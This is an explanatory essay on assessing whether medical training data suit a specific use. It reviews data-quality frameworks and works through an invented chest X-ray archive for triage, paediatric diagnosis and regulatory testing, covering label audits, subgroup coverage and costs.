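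Ratti and Zuchowski also want developers to show that a model's output can serve its purpose. One of their examples is a well-known model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals treated them so intensively that few died. But the model was meant for triage, which depends on how much danger a patient would be in without that treatment. The data covered the right patients, and the deaths may all have been recorded correctly, so finding the fault required knowing both the model's purpose and how hospitals treated patients with asthma.

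Knowledge of the subject also exposed a model that supposedly recognised 32 types of cancer from traces of microbial DNA with 95 to 100 percent accuracy. Some of the microbes it picked out had never been reported in humans. Critics later showed that human DNA had been misidentified as microbial DNA.

Ratti and Zuchowski illustrate their proposal with past failures but don't test whether following it leads to better decisions. They also don't specify how similar a new setting has to be, which is often the hardest part to judge.

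### What the tools can establish without knowing the use

Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, reviewed 120 publications and condensed 461 terms for aspects of data quality into 15 dimensions. METRIC lists what to look into but does not provide a score, and they did not design it to judge a dataset "in vacuum". Some of its checks hardly depend on the use, such as looking for duplicates or for contradictory records, like a patient who has kidney stones but no kidneys. Others require knowing the use, because whether data are representative or recent enough depends on which patients the model will be used for, and when.

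They recommend starting with six of the dimensions, which only partly support the mismatch claim. The six include the variety of patients and sources and how far the data differ between groups, but also the amount of data, class balance, and human errors such as wrong labels. The ranking is their own estimate. They also found that experiments on data quality in deep learning mostly vary what is easy to vary, such as the number of examples or wrong labels, while few experiments test models on new kinds of data. Researchers have therefore learned more about the faults that are manageable under the mismatch claim than about the mismatch itself.

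*Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, turned part of METRIC into calculations. It collected 60 measures and applied 16 of them to a public dataset of 21,837 heart recordings. The recordings were complete and contained no duplicates. A measure of variety gave 2.00 for sex, meaning an even split between men and women, and fell to 1.47 in a test subset of 4,000 men and 1,000 women. For recording devices, the same measure fell from 5.59 to 1.00 in a subset from a single type of device. Using only one type would be a serious fault in data for a model that many hospitals will use, but not in data for a model used only at a hospital that owns just that device.

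Becker and colleagues could not measure label noise because most recordings had only one annotator, so there were no other labels to compare. Ages appeared to span 298 years because the dataset's makers had recorded the oldest patients' ages as 300 to protect their privacy. Anyone who didn't know this would get the average age wrong. Becker and colleagues did not set thresholds separating good values from bad, and they doubt that fixed thresholds could work across uses.

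Marteau, Hornback and colleagues (2025), in *An AI Implementation Science Study to Improve Trustworthy Data*, met the same limit at Shriners Children's, a North American hospital group. They could run some METRIC checks on all the group's records, such as comparing missing values between hospitals. But they thought representativeness could only be assessed for a particular use case, because someone has to define the target population. When they studied one facial condition, clinicians had to explain that a single operation can generate several procedure codes, so counting codes would have overestimated the number of operations.

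Other tools assess a dataset's documentation. A datasheet is a set of questions for a dataset's makers about why and how they created it, what it contains, and how they distribute and maintain it. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) argues that open-ended answers give reviewers no way to measure quality. It proposes DataRubrics instead, which has ten categories, such as the annotators, their guidelines and the quality checks. In each category, a person or a language model assigns defined labels and must cite the passage that supports them.

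DataRubrics assesses a dataset from the paper that describes it, not from the data itself, so an assessor can learn that specialists checked the labels but not whether the labels are right. Assessors also make mistakes when judging from the paper. Winata and colleagues rechecked 100 human judgements that had already passed a second expert's review and found that 26 percent were wrong.

| Tool | What it examines | What it can establish without the use | What it leaves open |
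|---|---|---|---|
| METRIC and Metric Hub | The data | Missing values, duplicates, contradictions, how varied the records are | Whether the variety is the right kind, and which values are acceptable |
| Datasheet | The makers' answers | What the makers report about origin and processing | Whether the answers are true, and whether the data suit a new use |
| DataRubrics | A paper about the dataset | Whether the paper describes annotators, guidelines and checks | Whether the labels are right, and for what purpose |

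These checks are worth doing, because a dataset with thousands of unexplained duplicates needs investigating whatever its intended use. But they can only rule a dataset out or raise questions about it.

### Evidence for one claim at a time

In *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations, more than half of whom worked on AI for vehicles and other safety-critical uses. The researchers propose that developers collect evidence for a specific claim about a dataset, such as that it is good enough to train a certain model or to show that the model is safe. The second claim may need much stronger evidence than the first.

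One interviewee managed a product that analyses crashes using data from hardware inside the vehicles, but the worst crashes destroy that hardware. The team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the worst 10 percent, which account for 95 percent of fatal accidents. Taken literally, these figures mean the recorded crashes would understate the share of crashes that are fatal by a factor of 18, because the recorded 90 percent include only 5 percent of the fatal ones. The data might still support a claim about minor collisions.

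An engineer described how a team looked for wrong labels in a collection too large to inspect. They trained a model on the labels and rechecked the recordings it fitted worst. This finds isolated mistakes, but if the annotators made the same mistake throughout, the model would learn it and fit the mislabelled recordings well. To find mistakes like that, a team needs a standard that doesn't come from the same annotators.

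Several interviewees also described organisations where each team was responsible for one source, model or check, and nobody was responsible for the whole chain. Gopinath and colleagues recruited some interviewees through their own networks and acknowledge that their proposal still needs testing in other organisations.

### A procedure

The following steps combine these ideas with lessons from the failures in medicine and elsewhere. One named person should be responsible for all of them. The cheapest steps mostly come early, because they can end the assessment before anyone pays for specialists.

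1. **State the use and the cost of errors.** Describe who will act on the output and what happens when it is wrong. Decide what performance would be acceptable before seeing any results, because people tend to find reasons to accept a model they have already built.
2. **List the required cases, target and conditions.** Include the patients, equipment, place and period, and say how the recorded label differs from what the user wants to know.
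3. **Check origin and permission.** Stop if nobody can trace the records, or if the permission doesn't cover this use.
4. **Compare coverage by subgroup.** Count the patients, and separately the ill patients, in each group that the model will meet. A group can be large and still contain hardly any cases.
5. **Audit the labels against an independent standard.** Draw a random sample that includes negative labels. Use assessors who can't see the old label and who have better evidence than the first labeller had. Count the errors separately for each group.
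6. **Test on data from the deployment setting.** Do this before the output affects anyone, with enough cases and no leakage.
7. **Record excluded uses.** Publish them with the data, together with the reasons. Users who have never met the makers, as in Wallis's objection, need this most.
8. **Monitor and reassess.** Decide in advance which changes will trigger a new assessment, such as a new machine or a new disease.

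Steps 4 and 5 detect different problems. A group can be well represented but badly labelled, for example when records omit most of its diagnoses, or it can be correctly labelled but almost absent from the dataset.

### Sorting adult films at the hospital

The figures for the X-ray archive from here on are invented. Of its 50,000 films, 20,000 come from portable machines, which the hospital uses for patients too ill to leave their beds. The software marked 5,000 films as pneumonia.

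The radiology department wants a model to sort films that a radiologist will read anyway, so an error causes only a delay. The department decides that at least 75 percent of pneumonia cases should be in the first third of the queue, and no more than 5 percent in the last third. The films come from its own wards and machines, and the hospital's agreement with patients lets it and outside organisations use them to build and test diagnostic software. Coverage also looks good, with thousands of cases from each type of machine.

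For the label audit, three specialists review 400 films with a positive label and 800 with a negative one, together with the patients' later scans and blood tests. Of the positive labels, 60 are wrong. Of the patients with a negative label, 16 had pneumonia, and 12 of their films were among the 320 taken with a portable machine. The results, scaled up to the whole archive, are as follows.

| | Portable | Fixed | All |
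|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Films wrongly marked as pneumonia | 300 | 450 | 750 |
| Pneumonia cases the labels missed | 675 | 225 | 900 |
| All true pneumonia cases | 2,375 | 2,775 | 5,150 |
| Share of true cases missed | 28% | 8% | 17% |

Only 3.3 percent of labels are wrong, but the labels miss more than a quarter of the cases on portable films. If the errors were equally likely on both kinds of film, only about one audit in 200 would find at least 12 of the 16 missed cases on portable films. The errors are therefore probably systematic, and they affect the ranking. By the formula for label errors, a 60 percent chance of pneumonia would appear as 44 percent for a patient imaged on a portable machine. That patient would be placed in the queue behind a patient imaged on a fixed machine whose 50 percent chance would appear as 47 percent.

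The department can correct for this by using separate error rates for the two types of machine. But the correction for portable films is based on 12 missed cases, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 41 percent. So the department also needs to test the corrected model. For a month, it runs the model without showing anyone the output, and the specialists label 1,000 new films by the same standard as before.

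They find 103 cases of pneumonia. The model put 84 of them (82 percent) in the first third of the queue. On portable films, it put 37 of 48 cases (77 percent) in the first third, but with so few cases the true figure could be as low as 63 percent. Only three of the 103 cases were in the last third, but the true share could be as high as 8 percent, which would exceed the department's limit. The department therefore adds a rule that a radiologist must read every film within 12 hours.

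With that rule, the archive is fit for sorting adult films in this department. Its patients and machines match the department's, and the main label fault has a correction. The model met both targets in the test, but only narrowly, so a backstop is sensible. The verdict would change if the model missed either target in a later test, or if the hospital bought different portable machines.

It would also change if someone proposed that radiologists stop reading the films at the end of the queue. That would be a new use, because an error would then cause a pneumonia to be missed rather than diagnosed late. The department should list this use as excluded.

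Monitoring is complicated by the model's effect on radiologists, who may look harder at films near the front of the queue. The labels in their reports will then partly reflect the model's ranking. Article 10 calls for developers to pay particular attention to outputs that influence later inputs. The department can deal with this by having someone read a small random sample of films each month without knowing the model's ranking.

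### Finding pneumonia in children

The clinics want a model that tells a doctor whether a child has pneumonia. No radiologist is on site, so a doctor might send a child home because of a wrong answer. The model needs to miss few cases and give calibrated probabilities that help the doctor decide whom to send to hospital.

The agreement with patients also covers this use, so the clinics can move past step 3. The archive contains no data from children, so the assessment ends at step 4 and the clinics don't need to pay for a label audit.

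The archive is therefore unfit for building or testing this model on its own.

Films of children from the clinics could change that verdict. If 5 percent of the children have pneumonia, the clinics would need about 2,800 films to get 138 cases, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90 percent to within about 5 points. The adult films might then be useful for early training. To find out, the clinics could train one model on both sets of films and another on the children's films alone, then test both on children whose films were in neither training set. If the model trained on both sets did clearly better, the archive would be fit to supplement the children's films.

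### Testing a product before approval

The agency wants to know what share of pneumonia cases a finished product will miss at the hospitals that buy it. It will reject any product with a sensitivity below 90 percent. An error could affect every patient whose hospital uses the product, or keep a good product off the market.

The audit shows that the agency would reject a perfect product if it used the archive's original labels. Of the 5,000 films marked as pneumonia, 4,250 show it. A perfect product would flag only those, so its measured sensitivity would be 85 percent. A product that copied the software's mistakes would score 100 percent. An agency that knew only that 96.7 percent of the labels were correct would probably not expect these results.

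Coverage is also a problem, because all the films come from one hospital and the product will run in many. While checking where the films came from, the agency learns that 8,000 of them have been public since 2022. The product's developer may have trained on them, so the agency would have to leave them out.

The archive is unfit for deciding on approval. But the 1,200 films that the specialists relabelled, excluding any that are public, could support a narrower claim about the product's performance on adult inpatients at this hospital. The 1,200 films include 356 patients with pneumonia. Sixteen of these patients represent the 900 cases that the labels missed, so they must be weighted more heavily than the rest, which makes the sample only as precise as about 256 unweighted cases. That would still measure a sensitivity of 90 percent to within about 4 percentage points, or slightly less precisely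 without the public films.

To justify approving the product, the agency would need films from a varied sample of the hospitals likely to buy it, labelled to the same standard and never available to the developer. If the product did equally well at all of them, the agency would have reason to expect similar results elsewhere. If it did badly at one, the agency could approve it for a narrower group of hospitals or ask the developer to find the cause.

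### What a single score would have hidden

Suppose the hospital had published a quality score for the archive, calculated by averaging marks out of 100 for complete fields (99), absence of duplicates (100), correct labels (97), readable files (100) and documentation (90). All three users would see the same score of 97, although the archive is fit for one of them, unfit for another, and usable only in part by the third.

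Adding a mark for coverage wouldn't solve the problem. The clinics would give the archive 0 for its coverage of children, but the average would still be a respectable 81, because an average lets strengths make up for a fault that rules the dataset out. The review *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* likewise describes the quality of a medical dataset as "not a single scalar".

Becker and colleagues see some value in summary scores, which are easier to explain to users. They suggest several designs, including an average weighted for each use, a grade like those on food packaging, and a traffic light with a minimum for each measure. The traffic light is probably the safest of these for high-stakes work, because zero coverage would turn it red whatever the other scores. But setting the minimums still requires knowing the use. A general score may be more helpful for comparing versions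 of one dataset, for instance checking that an update hasn't introduced duplicates.

The score also doesn't show where the label errors are. A mark of 97 for correct labels could mean errors spread evenly over the archive, which would matter little for sorting films, or the errors the audit found, which push some of the sickest patients down the queue.

### What the procedure costs

Most of the cost is specialists' time. If three specialists each spend five minutes on a film, the audit of 1,200 films takes 300 hours and the month-long test takes another 250. At 100 euros an hour, the radiology department would spend 55,000 euros on both. Relabelling the whole archive would take 12,500 hours and cost 1.25 million euros, but would not show how the model performs on new films.

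The clinics reach their verdict with almost no effort, though a test on 2,800 children's films would take 700 hours. A full test for the agency would take longer. Measuring a sensitivity of 90 percent to within 3 points requires 385 pneumonia cases. If a tenth of the patients have pneumonia, that means about 3,850 films and over 960 hours, plus the work of getting permission from several hospitals. Measuring sensitivity that precisely at each hospital would multiply the number of films and hours needed.

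These sums are small for the maker of a widely sold product but not for a single clinic. A clinic that can't afford a full test could use the model only where a doctor checks every answer, which would make the model's accuracy less critical. The hospital can also lower the cost for later users by publishing its label audit and its checks of the data's origin. Each user would still have to pay to compare the archive with its own patients and test the model on its own films.
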